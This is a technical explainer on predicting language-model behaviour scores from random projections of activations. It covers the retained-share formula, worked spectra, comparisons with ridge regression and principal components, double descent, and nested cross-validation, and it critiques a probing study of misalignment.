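The activation spectrum is the list of variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the activations along their principal components, from largest to smallest. The spectrum and the number of directions k determine the retained share, which is the fraction of the score's linearly predictable variance that a linear regression on the projections could still predict with unlimited data. With only a few hundred prompts, errors in estimating the regression weights reduce the R² further.

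If the variance is the same along all d components, no direction is better than any other, and k random directions retain an average share of k/d. For 150 directions and a width of 5,120, that is 2.9%, in line with the rough calculation above.

If the activations vary along only r components and r is at most k, the retained share is 100%, even if the projection badly distorts the distances between individual activations. Within the r-dimensional subspace, an activation has r unknown coordinates, and its k random projections give k linear equations in them. Random equations are almost never redundant, so r of them are enough to solve for every coordinate.

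Real spectra should fall between these extremes, with some components much larger than others and few exactly zero. A signal along a component of variance λ then keeps a share of about

λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is the number that satisfies

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ) = k

with the sum running over all components. The number κ works as a soft threshold. A component with variance κ keeps half of its signal, one with much more variance keeps nearly all of it, and one with much less keeps very little.

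To see why the formula has this form, let xᵢ be the activation's deviation along component i, and let hᵢ be the list of the k random directions' weights on that component. The list of projections is then the sum of xᵢhᵢ over all components.

- To recover xᵢ, a regression has to distinguish its contribution from those of all the other components, which act as noise. With the best possible weights, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is λᵢ(hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ), where M is the covariance matrix of the noise.
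- The weights in hᵢ are independent of M. When k is large, the factor hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ averages over many random numbers and comes out almost the same for every component. Call it 1/κ.
- A signal-to-noise ratio of q gives an R² of q/(1 + q). With q = λᵢ/κ, this is λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
- The R² values for all the components must add up to k, because k independent features can account for exactly k components' worth of standardised variance. This condition fixes κ.

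When the variances are equal, the condition gives k/d. With fewer than k components, the sum can't reach k, so κ falls to zero and every component keeps its full share.

*Precise expressions for random projections* (Dereziński, Liao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula is accurate when k is smaller than the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any single direction. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the stable rank. In simulations and on benchmark datasets, the formula also accurately predicted the total variance that a projection loses for values of k well above the stable rank. *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse* (LeJeune, Patil and colleagues, 2022) proves a version without the stable-rank condition, for the limit in which k and d grow in proportion to each other. Both results cover random-sign directions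 as well as Gaussian ones.

When a behaviour score depends on several components, the retained share is an average of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), weighted by how much of the predictable variance each component explains.

### Two worked spectra

Suppose an activation has 20 components with variance 100 and 5,100 components with variance 1. The split and the variances are invented, but the total of 5,120 components is the width of Qwen2.5-32B. Solving for κ gives the following shares.

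| Random directions | κ | Retained share, signal in a large component | Retained share, signal in a small component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 331 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 150 | 36.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 9.6 | 91% | 9% |

A set of 150 random directions keeps almost three quarters of a signal that lies in the large components, even though no one has to identify those components first. Every random direction mixes in a little of every component, and the large components contribute more to each mixture because they vary more. The same directions lose 97% of a signal that lies in the small components. If the predictable variance were split equally between large and small components, the directions would keep 38% of it.

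Twenty directions keep only 23% of the signal in the 20 large components. The 5,100 small components have a combined variance of 5,100, against 2,000 for the large ones, and 20 projections are too few to separate the two groups. The stable rank is 7,100/100 = 71, so only the result for 20 directions meets the condition of Dereziński and colleagues' theorem. The results for the other two numbers of directions rely on the asymptotic theorem and on the experiments beyond the stable rank.

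These shares are averages over random draws. For a signal along one large component and k = 150, a single draw typically differs from the average by two or three percentage points, so an unlucky draw is not a serious risk in this example.

A spectrum that declines smoothly gives a similar picture without a sharp boundary. Dereziński and colleagues derive an explicit formula for variances that fall as a power of their rank. If the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i², the retained share for k directions is about

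1 / (1 + (i/m)²), where m = (2/π)(k + ½)

For k = 150, m is about 96. The tenth component keeps 99% of its signal, the 96th keeps half, the 300th keeps 9% and the 1,000th keeps less than 1%.

A single enormous component has little effect on how much of a signal random projections retain. Adding one with a variance of 1,000,000 to the 20 large and 5,100 small components lowers the retained share for a signal in a large component from 73.2% to 73.0% at k = 150. The enormous component dominates every projection, but it does so in a fixed pattern, so a regression can cancel it by using up about one direction. The cancellation requires large weights of opposite sign, which least squares allows but lasso and ridge penalize. Squaring the projections also makes cancellation harder, because the enormous component then multiplies the others instead of adding to them.

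Rescaling the activations before projecting them changes the spectrum and therefore the retained share. In the extreme case, dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1, would reduce the retained share of a signal in the large components from 73% to 2.9%. The same rescaling would not change the predictions of least squares on the full activations with unlimited data, because the weights would adjust. Standardising each original coordinate is milder and more common, and it could raise or lower the retained share depending on which coordinates carry the signal.

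This gives a rough check on Zhang and colleagues' results. With equal variance in all directions, raw projections onto 150 directions could reach an R² of at most 0.029, even if the full activations predicted the scores perfectly. Their cross-validated R² was 0.22 to 0.52. They squared the projections, but the squares are computed from the same 150 numbers, so they can't restore information the projection lost. The signal must therefore lie largely in directions with much more variance than average, unless most of the predictive power came from the activations' lengths, which the squares can capture.

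The retained share also gives a lower bound on the predictive information in the full activations. If Qwen's activations had the 20 large and 5,100 small components in the table, an R² of 0.52 from 150 raw projections would imply that a linear probe on all 5,120 coordinates could reach an R² of at least 0.71 with enough data.

An analyst can estimate a real model's spectrum from its activations, without fine-tuning the model or scoring any answers. There may be too few scored prompts for this, since 320 activations have at most 319 components with non-zero variance, even if the model uses more on other prompts. But unscored prompts are easy to collect, and a few tens of thousands would give a usable estimate of κ. The analyst would then know which components a given number of directions keeps, but would still need scores to learn which ones matter for the behaviour.

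### Experiments that vary the number of directions

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, tested how many random directions three networks need for classification. They first trained each network fully on its task and froze it. They then trained one linear classifier on the network's final features and others on Gaussian random projections of those features. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on principal components. The networks were

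- BERT-base, a language model, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither
- ViT-B/16, an image model, on 100 categories from ImageNet
- ResNet-50, an older kind of image model, on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100

| Network | Features kept | Accuracy, random directions | Accuracy, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | all 768 | 83.74% | 83.74% |
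| | 512 | 83.93% | 83.96% |
| | 64 | 83.64% | 83.70% |
| ViT-B/16 | all 768 | 94.02% | 94.02% |
| | 512 | 93.52% | 93.92% |
| | 64 | 93.28% | 93.98% |
| ResNet-50 | all 2,048 | 82.40% | 82.40% |
| | 1,024 | 81.32% | 81.42% |
| | 128 | 80.19% | 81.21% |

Replacing BERT's 768 features with projections onto 64 random directions lowered its score by 0.1 percentage points. This makes sense if the differences between the classes lie in directions of high variance. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma can't explain the result, because with 64 directions it guarantees to preserve the distances between at most 14 data points, however much error is allowed.

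Training would tend to make the features vary mostly between classes. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov cite research on neural collapse, in which continued training shrinks the variation within each class until the features cluster around their class averages. Most of the remaining variance is then between classes. BERT's task has three classes, whose averages lie in a plane, so a perfectly collapsed network would have only two components with any variance, and two random directions would be enough. Real networks don't collapse completely, so they may need more than two, but 64 is well above that minimum.

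ResNet-50 lost more, 2.21 points at 128 directions, although the paper's abstract puts the loss at around 1% for reductions of up to 16 times. About half of the 2.21 points was already lost at 1,024 directions. Principal components lost almost as much at that size, so the randomness of the directions probably didn't cause that half. From 1,024 to 128, random directions lost another 1.13 points and principal components only 0.21, and that difference is a better measure of the loss from choosing directions at random.

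All of these figures come from one random seed. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov suggest that BERT's gain of 0.19 points at 512 directions comes from filtering out noise, but a difference that small could easily be chance. They also tried training the projection matrix, starting from the random values. For ResNet-50 with 512 directions, the trained matrix scored 80.56%, compared with 81.20% for the fixed random matrix, and they attribute the drop to overfitting.

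In this experiment, BERT's features came from a network that had just been trained to make the classes easy to separate, whereas the study by Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning. There is therefore less reason to expect the relevant signal to dominate the variance in Zhang and colleagues' activations. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov note two further limits: they tested only the final layer, and their tasks have few classes compared with the number of features.

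Features not trained on the outcome can need far more directions. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* reports that 30,000 to 50,000 were needed to predict brain responses without loss. In the network used to get that range, accuracy rose quickly with the first directions and then levelled off. Three other networks scored almost the same with 30,000 directions as without projection.

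Several differences from the BERT experiment could account for the larger number. The features are a layer's entire output, with the vectors for all parts of the image joined end to end, so they have many more coordinates. The outcomes are responses from many recording sites in the brain, and some of these responses may depend on directions in which the features vary little. The performance measure is also different. Correlation with a continuous response can fall gradually as information is lost, whereas a classifier's accuracy changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary.

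The largest set of images for any one person or animal in the study has about 22,400 members. For a set of that size, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that 30,000 random directions preserve all squared pairwise distances to within about 5%. The usual explanation is therefore reasonable for 30,000 directions, but it is much weaker for 64 or 150.

### When a single random direction is enough

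Sometimes even one random direction predicts well. An early example comes from work on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which searches without labels for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 post, compares trained CCS probes with probes that still have their random initial weights. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes classified 75% of answers correctly on average.

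The experiment's scoring method is part of the explanation. If a direction has 75% accuracy, the opposite direction has 25%, so the plain average over random directions would be 50%. CCS can't distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong, so the evaluation reverses a probe's predictions if its accuracy is below 50%. This uses one bit of information from the labels. Reversal alone can't produce 75%, because with 1,000 test examples and no signal it would raise the average only to about 51%.

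The rest must come from the activations, and we can use an argument by Blum to estimate how strong the signal has to be. Let w be the direction that separates true from false, and consider an activation at an angle α to it. A random direction, projected onto the plane containing w and the activation, is equally likely to point anywhere in that plane. If it points within 90° of w, it misclassifies the activation with probability α/180°. An error rate of 25% corresponds to an angle of 45°, at which the activation's component along w accounts for half of its squared length.

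That is a large share for one direction out of thousands, but the setup makes a large share more likely. CCS compares a model's activations for the same question with the answers "yes" and "no". The comparison largely cancels whatever the two have in common, such as the topic, so truth makes up more of what remains. The post also includes only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reaches at least 90%, and one of the two models, UnifiedQA, was built specifically to answer questions.

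In the same post, removing the direction that CCS had found in UnifiedQA and searching again gave another direction that was almost as accurate, 91% against 92%. Repeating this gave 20 perpendicular directions with only a slight decline in average accuracy. But removing just the difference between the average true and average false activations reduced accuracy to about 50%. A strong signal along that one direction would explain both findings, since many other directions overlap with it enough to classify well.

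In a reply to the post, one of the CCS researchers accepted the result for the easiest datasets and for UnifiedQA, but doubted that it holds for most models and datasets, and recalled getting close to chance in one earlier test. The formula for the retained share is another reason for caution, because with one random direction (k = 1), a signal keeps roughly its own fraction of the total variance. In the example with 20 large and 5,100 small components, one direction would keep about 1.4% of a signal along a large component, while 150 directions would keep 73%.

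## Random projection compared with ridge regression and principal components

The retained share does not account for errors in the weights of a regression fitted to a few hundred prompts, and these errors grow with the number of directions. Ridge regression on all 5,120 coordinates and regression on principal components face the same problem. Both generally predict better than a single random projection when the activations fit in memory.

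### Compressed least squares

Maillard and Munos analysed ordinary least squares on k random projections in 2009 and called it compressed least squares. It involves no penalty and no squaring. Suppose that the score is a linear function of the activation plus noise of variance σ². Apart from the noise in the score itself, the predictions then go wrong for two reasons:

- The projection loses part of the signal. This error shrinks as k grows.
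- The k weights adapt to the noise in the n training scores. This error grows with k.

On the training prompts, the noise in the weights adds σ²k/n to the average squared error, measured against noise-free scores. It adds more on new prompts, where Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, gives σ²k/(n − k − 1) for least squares with k Gaussian features. With k = 150 directions and n = 256 training prompts, the noise adds 0.59σ² on the training prompts and 1.43σ² on new ones.

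The lost signal is harder to calculate, and researchers have improved the bounds on it in several steps. Maillard and Munos showed that it is at most of order log(n)/k. Kabán removed the logarithm in 2014. As Thanei and colleagues restate Kabán's result, the average error on the training prompts is at most

σ²k/n + (S + T|w|²)/k

where S is the variance of the linearly predictable part of the score, T is the total variance of the activations, and |w| is the length of the best weight vector.

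This bound is often too loose to be useful. In the earlier example, 20 components have variance 100 and 5,100 have variance 1. If the score has variance 1 and the large components predict 60% of it, then S is 0.6, T is 7,100 and |w|² is 0.6/100 = 0.006, so the bound on the lost signal is 43.2/k. At k = 45 the bound is 0.96, which exceeds the whole signal, while the actual loss is about 0.35. If the signal were in the small components instead, |w|² would be 0.6 and the bound would exceed the whole signal until k passed 7,100, which is well above the width of the model.

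Thanei and colleagues point out that Kabán's bound is usually weaker than the one an analyst gets by setting every weight to zero. They derive a tighter bound with a separate factor for each component. Their expression simplifies to a guarantee that a component with variance λ keeps a share of at least

λ / (λ + (T + λ)/k)

The guarantee has the same form as the retained share λ/(λ + κ), with (T + λ)/k in place of the threshold κ. For a large component and k = 150, (T + λ)/k is 48 and κ is 36.7, so the guaranteed share is 68% and the actual share is 73%.

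Slawski calls the original bound on the lost signal crude and argues that even Thanei and colleagues' tighter version fails to capture the effect of the spectrum. If the activations vary along only r components, r random directions are enough to keep the whole signal. But for activations that vary equally along 20 components and no others, the tighter bound still allows a 12% loss with 150 directions. Slawski compares random directions with the top r principal components and proves that on the order of r log(n) directions give a similar error bound. Slawski also cites a sharper result by Halko and colleagues for Gaussian directions. With 2r + 1 of them, the variance in the activations that the projections fail to reproduce is, on average, at most twice the variance that the top r components leave out.

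These comparisons are most useful when the spectrum falls quickly, because the top components then leave out very little variance. In the example with 20 large components, the small components hold 5,100 of the total variance of 7,100. The guarantee for 41 directions is uninformative here because its bound, twice 5,100, is more than the total.

### Choosing the number of directions

The same example shows how the two errors trade off. The signal that the projection loses acts as extra noise, because with Gaussian activations it is independent of the k projections. The test error, as a fraction of the score's variance, is therefore about

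(1 − 0.6 × retained share) × (1 + k/(n − k − 1))

Five-fold cross-validation on question sets the size of Zhang and colleagues' would leave 256 or 1,131 questions for training. The table gives the resulting R² for this invented spectrum.

| Random directions | Retained share | R², 256 training prompts | R², 1,131 training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
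| 100 | 64% | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 73% | −0.36 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 79% | −1.44 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 91% | more weights than prompts | 0.19 |

When there are fewer directions than training prompts, the best number of directions for 256 prompts is about 45, which gives an R² of only 0.09. For 1,131 prompts, the best number is about 200, which gives an R² of 0.36. A perfect linear predictor would reach 0.60 in both cases.

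With 256 prompts and 150 directions, least squares does worse than predicting the mean. Zhang and colleagues obtained an R² of at least 0.22 from 150 features and 320 questions, but they used a lasso, which limits noise in the weights, and their activations have a different spectrum.

### Ridge regression on all the coordinates

Ridge regression doesn't require reducing the number of coordinates first, even with 5,120 coordinates and only 256 prompts. Its penalty gives a single solution where least squares would have infinitely many.

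The computation doesn't require a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix either. Let X be the table of activations, with one row per prompt, and y the list of scores. The ridge weights are

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + cI)⁻¹y

where c is the penalty multiplier and I is the identity matrix. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of training activations, so it has only n rows and n columns.

For example, suppose two training prompts have the activations (2, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 2, 1), with scores 7 points below and 7 points above average. Each activation has an inner product of 6 with itself and 0 with the other. With c = 1 and no constant term, the matrix to invert is 7 times the identity, so the two prompts' coefficients are −1 and 1. A new activation (3, 2, 0, 0) has inner products of 8 and 2 with the training activations, so its predicted score is (−1 × 8) + (1 × 2) = −6, or 6 points below average. The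 corresponding weights on the four coordinates are (−2, 0, 2, 2), which give the same prediction.

Using inner products this way removes most of the computational reason to project. For 1,414 prompts, calculating all the inner products takes about 10 billion multiplications and projecting onto 150 directions takes about 1 billion, but a laptop can do either in seconds.

The same method works for squared projections. If a and b are the activations for two prompts, the average similarity of their squared features over random directions is |a|²|b|² + 2(a·b)². Ridge regression with this kernel is therefore equivalent to using infinitely many random directions, but needs only a 320 × 320 matrix for 320 questions.

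Bach gives a formula for the test error of ridge regression in the limit where the numbers of examples and coordinates grow in proportion. For the example above it becomes

(0.6 × (κ/(100 + κ))² + 0.4) / (1 − D/n), where D = Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²

Here κ is a threshold that rises with the penalty. The numerator is the signal lost to shrinkage plus the 40% of the score's variance that is noise. The denominator accounts for noise in the weights, and D is the effective number of weights. With 256 training prompts, the best penalty gives a κ of about 24, a D of about 21 and an R² of about 0.54. With 1,131 prompts, R² is about 0.58. The best random projections in the table reach an R² of 0.09 with 256 prompts and 0.36 with 1,131.

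The choice of penalty matters little in this example. Even a penalty close to zero gives an R² of 0.54, because the 5,100 small components absorb the noise in the training scores while adding little to predictions for new prompts. Bach calls this effect self-induced regularisation and notes that it removes most of the noise only for spectra for which D is much smaller than n. An analyst with real activations would still have to choose the penalty by cross-validation.

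### Why a projection resembles a penalty

With unlimited data, ridge regression multiplies the correct weight on a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + κ), where κ is the penalty. Compressed least squares does the same on average over random draws of the directions, but the number of directions determines κ. LeJeune and colleagues prove more generally that solving a linear system on projected data is equivalent, to first order, to adding a ridge penalty in the original space, with fewer directions corresponding to a larger penalty.

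The equivalence holds only on average, and an analyst who draws one projection doesn't get the average. Let s be the retained share. Averaged over draws, the fit predicts s times the signal, which leaves an error of (1 − s)² as a share of the signal's variance. Any single draw also scatters around that average, which adds s(1 − s). The sum is

(1 − s)² + s(1 − s) = 1 − s

When s = 73%, the projection loses 27% of the signal's variance, 7% to shrinkage and 20% to scatter. Ridge regression with the same κ loses only the 7% from shrinkage.

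Noise in the weights makes the difference even larger. Least squares on 150 projections estimates 150 weights. Ridge regression with the same κ has 5,120 weights, but it shrinks most of them so strongly that they can't fit much noise, and their effective number is only about 14.

### Averaging over many projections

Drawing several sets of directions, fitting a regression on each and averaging the predictions reduces the scatter. The effect of averaging is easiest to see when each fit uses a random subset of the original features and the features are orthogonal and equally scaled. If every fit keeps m of the p features, each feature appears in a fraction m/p of the fits and has a weight of zero in the others, so its average weight is m/p times its least-squares weight. Ridge regression with a penalty of (p − m)/m shrinks the weights by the same factor, as *Randomization as Regularization*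 (2019) also finds. For example, keeping half the features corresponds to a penalty of 1, which halves every weight.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that the average of many fits on random Gaussian projections approaches ridge regression on the original coordinates, with a rescaled penalty. *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles* (2023) derives the corresponding equation for a wider class of random projections. Thanei and colleagues prove that averaging never increases the expected error, and in their simulations it reduces it substantially.

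Averaging many least-squares fits, each on a random subset of the features, can match the error of ridge regression with the best penalty. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) show this in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* for uncorrelated Gaussian features with equal variance and random Gaussian true weights, provided the analyst chooses the best subset size. No linear method has lower error in that setting.

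The improvement is large in the example with 256 training prompts and 150 directions. The error of an average over K projections is 1/K times the error of a single fit plus (1 − 1/K) times the error of an infinite ensemble. Applying Bach's ridge formula to the infinite ensemble gives:

| Projections averaged | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| no limit | 0.53 |

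A set of 100 projections, each with 150 directions, produces 15,000 numbers per activation, almost three times the 5,120 original coordinates. At this scale, averaging takes a lot of computation to approximate a ridge fit that the analyst can compute directly.

Using many more directions in a single fit has a similar result. Once k exceeds n, many sets of weights fit the training scores exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Bach shows that the error becomes extremely large when k is close to n and then falls as k increases, a pattern known as double descent. In the example with 256 prompts, R² would be about 0.37 with 1,000 directions and 0.51 with 5,000. With more directions, it approaches 0.54, the value for ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero. Bach notes that the analyst can compute this limit from the original data without projecting.

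### Principal components

Regression on principal components keeps or drops each component entirely, while random projection keeps a share of each that falls gradually with the component's variance. Suppose the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i², and the analyst keeps 150 features. The top 150 principal components keep all of a signal in the 140th component and none of a signal in the 151st. With 150 random directions, those shares are 32% and 29%.

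The sharp cut works well when the signal lies in the large components. In the example with 256 training prompts, an analyst who knew the 20 large components could regress on those alone and reach an R² of about 0.57, slightly above ridge regression. Estimating the components from the activations would lower that R² somewhat, but the estimate can also use unscored prompts.

Slawski compared the two methods on simulated data with 1,000 examples, 500 variables and variances that fell as 1/i². Regression on principal components did best with 40 components, and compressed least squares with 80 random directions. With little noise in the outcomes, their prediction errors were about 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.125 for least squares on all the variables. With more noise, they were about 0.1 and 0.15, against 2. Random projection therefore gave most of the improvement over least squares, but it needed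 twice as many features as principal components.

Principal components have also worked well on language-model activations. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, using posts from Twitter and Reddit. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question scores higher than a randomly chosen informational one. For a probe based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, using 64 components instead of all the coordinates changed AUROC by less than one percentage point.

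That comparison is a weak test of whether the discarded components matter. A difference-of-means probe doesn't adjust its weights for the variance of each direction, so a low-variance direction contributes little to its score even if it separates the groups perfectly. Logistic regression can give such a direction a large weight. Yao and colleagues also trained logistic and hinge-loss classifiers on the 64 components. These classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 for the Twitter data and 0.8 to 0.85 for Reddit on last-token activations, so the components held much of the relevant information. But the paper doesn't compare them with classifiers trained on all coordinates.

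Thousands of components that each explain very little of the variance can together explain a lot of it. In the example with 20 large components, the 21st explains 0.014% of the variance, but the 5,100 small components together explain 72%. Yao and colleagues argue that later components can be ignored because the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance, which doesn't follow for the same reason.

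The usual objection to principal components is that they can discard a low-variance direction that matters. This applies if a behaviour depends on something rare. For example, a feature that shifts 1% of activations by 5 units along some direction adds only about 0.25 to the variance in that direction. The feature could determine the model's behaviour on the prompts where it occurs and still not appear among the top components.

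Random directions help only a little. They don't discard low-variance directions completely, but in the example they keep only 2.7% of a signal in the small components at k = 150, which is far too little to outweigh the noise in 150 estimated weights. With 256 prompts, ridge regression on all the coordinates would also have an R² of about zero in the same example. Slawski knows of no case in which compressed least squares does substantially better than principal components. Finding a weak direction takes more scored prompts or a method that uses the scores to choose directions.

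### When random projection is the better choice

The usual practical constraints did not apply to Zhang and colleagues' regressions, since one layer's activations for 1,414 prompts take up about 29 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Their regression tables cover only the lasso on squared projections, so they don't show whether ridge regression or principal components would have predicted misalignment better.

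Storage becomes a constraint when an analyst wants to keep the activations from every layer and token. Projecting each vector onto 150 directions reduces the activations for a 20-token prompt from 6.6 million numbers to 192,000. The analyst can project each activation as the model produces it and discard the original. Random projection needs just one pass over the data and is easy to divide among processors, which Slawski lists as advantages over principal components.

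Very wide features justify random projection only when there are also many examples. Joining the last-token activations of all 64 layers gives 327,680 coordinates per prompt, but with 1,414 prompts, ridge regression still needs only a 1,414 × 1,414 matrix. With a million prompts, that matrix would have a trillion entries. The alternative, a matrix with one row and column per coordinate, would have about 107 billion. In that case, random projection makes an otherwise impractical regression feasible.

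Sometimes the features don't all fit on one machine, or privacy rules bar any one machine from accessing them all. Heinze, McWilliams and colleagues (2014), in *Loco*, split the features among several machines. Each machine keeps its own features in full, receives random projections of the others, and fits a ridge regression on the combination. It then returns weights only for its own features, so the final weights refer to the original features. The machines exchange data only once.

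In other cases the original data are never stored. In *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles*, Reeve and Kabán (2021) describe sensors that record random projections directly and optical hardware that computes them in parallel. They prove that averages of regressions on such data can come close to the best achievable error rate if the spectrum falls fast enough.

Random directions are also useful when the features must not depend on the dataset. An analyst can choose them before collecting any prompts, reproduce them from a random seed, and use them unchanged on every dataset from the same model. Principal components change with the data, and because Yao and colleagues computed separate components for each dataset, they had to convert their probes back to the original coordinates to compare them.

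For extremely large datasets, an analyst can compress the examples as well as the variables. In *Bidirectional Random Projections*, Lan and Yang (2026) project the variables and then replace the n examples with a smaller number of random mixtures of those examples. Their error bound is higher than the bound for projecting the variables alone, but the difference shrinks as the number of mixtures grows. Measured errors on three datasets followed the same pattern.

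## Overfitting after the projection

Zhang and colleagues projected onto 150 directions, which gave them fewer features than questions, but least squares on those features could still fit a lot of noise. With 320 questions, 150 features unrelated to the scores give an average R² of 0.47 on the questions used for the fit.

### How much useless features explain

For k useless features and n examples, the expected in-sample R² of a least-squares fit with a constant is

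k / (n − 1)

The argument is geometric:

- Subtract the mean from the scores. The n deviations sum to zero, so as a vector they can point in only n − 1 independent directions.
- Least squares finds the combination of features that comes closest to this vector. R² is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the k-dimensional space spanned by the features, once they too have had their means subtracted.
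- If the features are unrelated to the scores, the vector has no tendency to point towards that space or away from it. Each of the n − 1 directions therefore gets an equal share of the squared length on average, and k of them together get k/(n − 1).

Three prompts are enough to check the formula. Suppose their scores are 70, 71 and 75, and a single useless feature has the values −1, 0 and 1. The scores can be matched to the feature values in six ways, which give R² values of 0.89, 0.57 and 0.04, each twice. The average is 0.5, which is 1/(3 − 1).

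The features can have any distribution, so the result also covers squared projections. For 150 features, it gives an expected R² of 150/319 = 0.47 with 320 questions and 150/1,413 = 0.11 with 1,414. If the scores are roughly normal, the R² for 320 questions will usually fall between 0.39 and 0.55. Zhang and colleagues' eight R² values for their 320-question benchmark run from 0.22 to 0.52, and they are evidence of predictive power only because they are cross-validated.

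Useless features make predictions on new prompts worse. In a least-squares fit with n training prompts and k features, noise in the weights adds k/(n − k − 1) times the noise variance to the error. If the features are useless, all the variance is noise, so the expected R² is −k/(n − k − 1). With 150 features, that is about −1.4 for 256 training prompts and about −0.15 for 1,131.

### The error peak

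The damage is worst when the number of features is close to the number of training prompts, which is the double descent described earlier. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact error of least squares for independent Gaussian features, using the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly when there are more features than examples. The formula gives the following R² values for useless features and 256 training prompts.

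| Useless features | R², training prompts | R², new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| 150 | 0.59 | −1.4 |
| 200 | 0.78 | −3.6 |
| 250 | 0.98 | −50 |
| 255 to 257 | 1.00 | no finite average |
| 500 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

A case with two training prompts and two features shows where the enormous errors come from. Suppose the first prompt has projections of 10 and 10 and a score of 0, while the second has projections of 10 and 10.1 and a score of 1. The difference of 1 in the scores may be pure noise, but an exact fit has to reproduce it from a difference of 0.1 in the second projection, which requires weights of −10 and 10. For a new prompt with projections of 10 and 11, the fit predicts a score of 10, far outside the range of the training scores.

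When the number of features k is close to the number of training prompts n, some combination of features almost always varies very little across those prompts, and the fit puts very large weights on it. When k is much larger than n, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the analyst can choose one with small weights.

In Bach's analysis, the peak appears even when the scores are an exact linear function of the activations, because the part of the signal that the projection misses acts as noise.

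Collecting more prompts can also make a fit worse, as *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) points out. With 150 useless features, the formula gives an R² of about −1 for 75 training prompts, −16 for 140, and −1 again for 300. An analyst who keeps k at 150 while slowly expanding a small dataset would pass through this peak in error.

A suitable penalty on the weights removes the peak. In the two-prompt example, ridge regression with a penalty multiplier of 1 gives weights of 0 and 0.05 instead of −10 and 10, and predicts 0.55 for the new prompt. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* proves that, for features with equal variance in all directions, ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse on average as the analyst adds random projections or training examples. Lasso can go further and set every weight to zero, so that it predicts the mean.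 With either method, a very small penalty leaves most of the peak in place, and the analyst has to use the data to choose the strength.

### Choices that overfit under cross-validation

Cross-validation shows when weights have been fitted to noise, but it doesn't prevent overfitting when the analyst chooses between options by comparing their cross-validated scores. Each score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many is probably too high.

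A regression on random projections involves at least five choices: the number of directions (k), the layer, the token position or average used for the prompt vector, the strength of the penalty, and the random seed for the directions. An analyst who tries five values of k, 64 layers, two kinds of prompt vector and 20 seeds has 12,800 fits to compare before varying the penalty.

The random seed is the easiest setting to abuse because it has no scientific meaning. If R² is roughly normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 seeds will look about 0.09 better than the average seed, and the best of 100 about 0.13 better.

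Some of that advantage may be real, since one set of directions can capture more of the signal than another. Suppose real differences between seeds have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the rest of the variance comes from chance agreement with these prompts. Real differences then make up (0.02/0.05)² = 16% of the variance, so the best of 20 seeds would be only about 0.015 better than average on new prompts, instead of 0.09.

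Searching over layers or penalties usually inflates the best score less than searching over the same number of seeds. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and neighbouring penalties give similar weights, so their scores are correlated and there are fewer independent chances of getting a high score by luck.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on the test data raises reported accuracy. It trained probes at 12 layers of each model and compared the accuracy of the best layer on the test data with that of a layer chosen using different data. The first was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This difference is small, but choosing on the test data matters more with few prompts and a weak signal, because the scores are then noisier and the differences between layers are smaller.

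### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation makes the choices inside the training data. With 320 prompts and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 64 prompts.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other 256, trying every combination of layer, number of directions and penalty, and keep the best combination.
3. Refit with that combination on all 256 prompts and predict the 64.
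4. Repeat with each of the other four sets of 64, making the choices afresh each time.

The R² of these predictions measures the whole procedure, including the search. The selected layer or number of directions may differ across the five rounds, so the R² doesn't describe any one setting. If the selections vary widely, the data don't clearly support a particular choice. The method is practical for regressions of this size, since 100 combinations with five inner folds take 2,505 fits in total.

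*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) probes whether a model represents a document as relevant to a search query. It uses separate validation queries to choose both the penalty and the layer, and describes choosing the layer by test performance as invalid model selection. A single split is enough if the analyst has separate test sets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and only then evaluates the chosen layer on other datasets.

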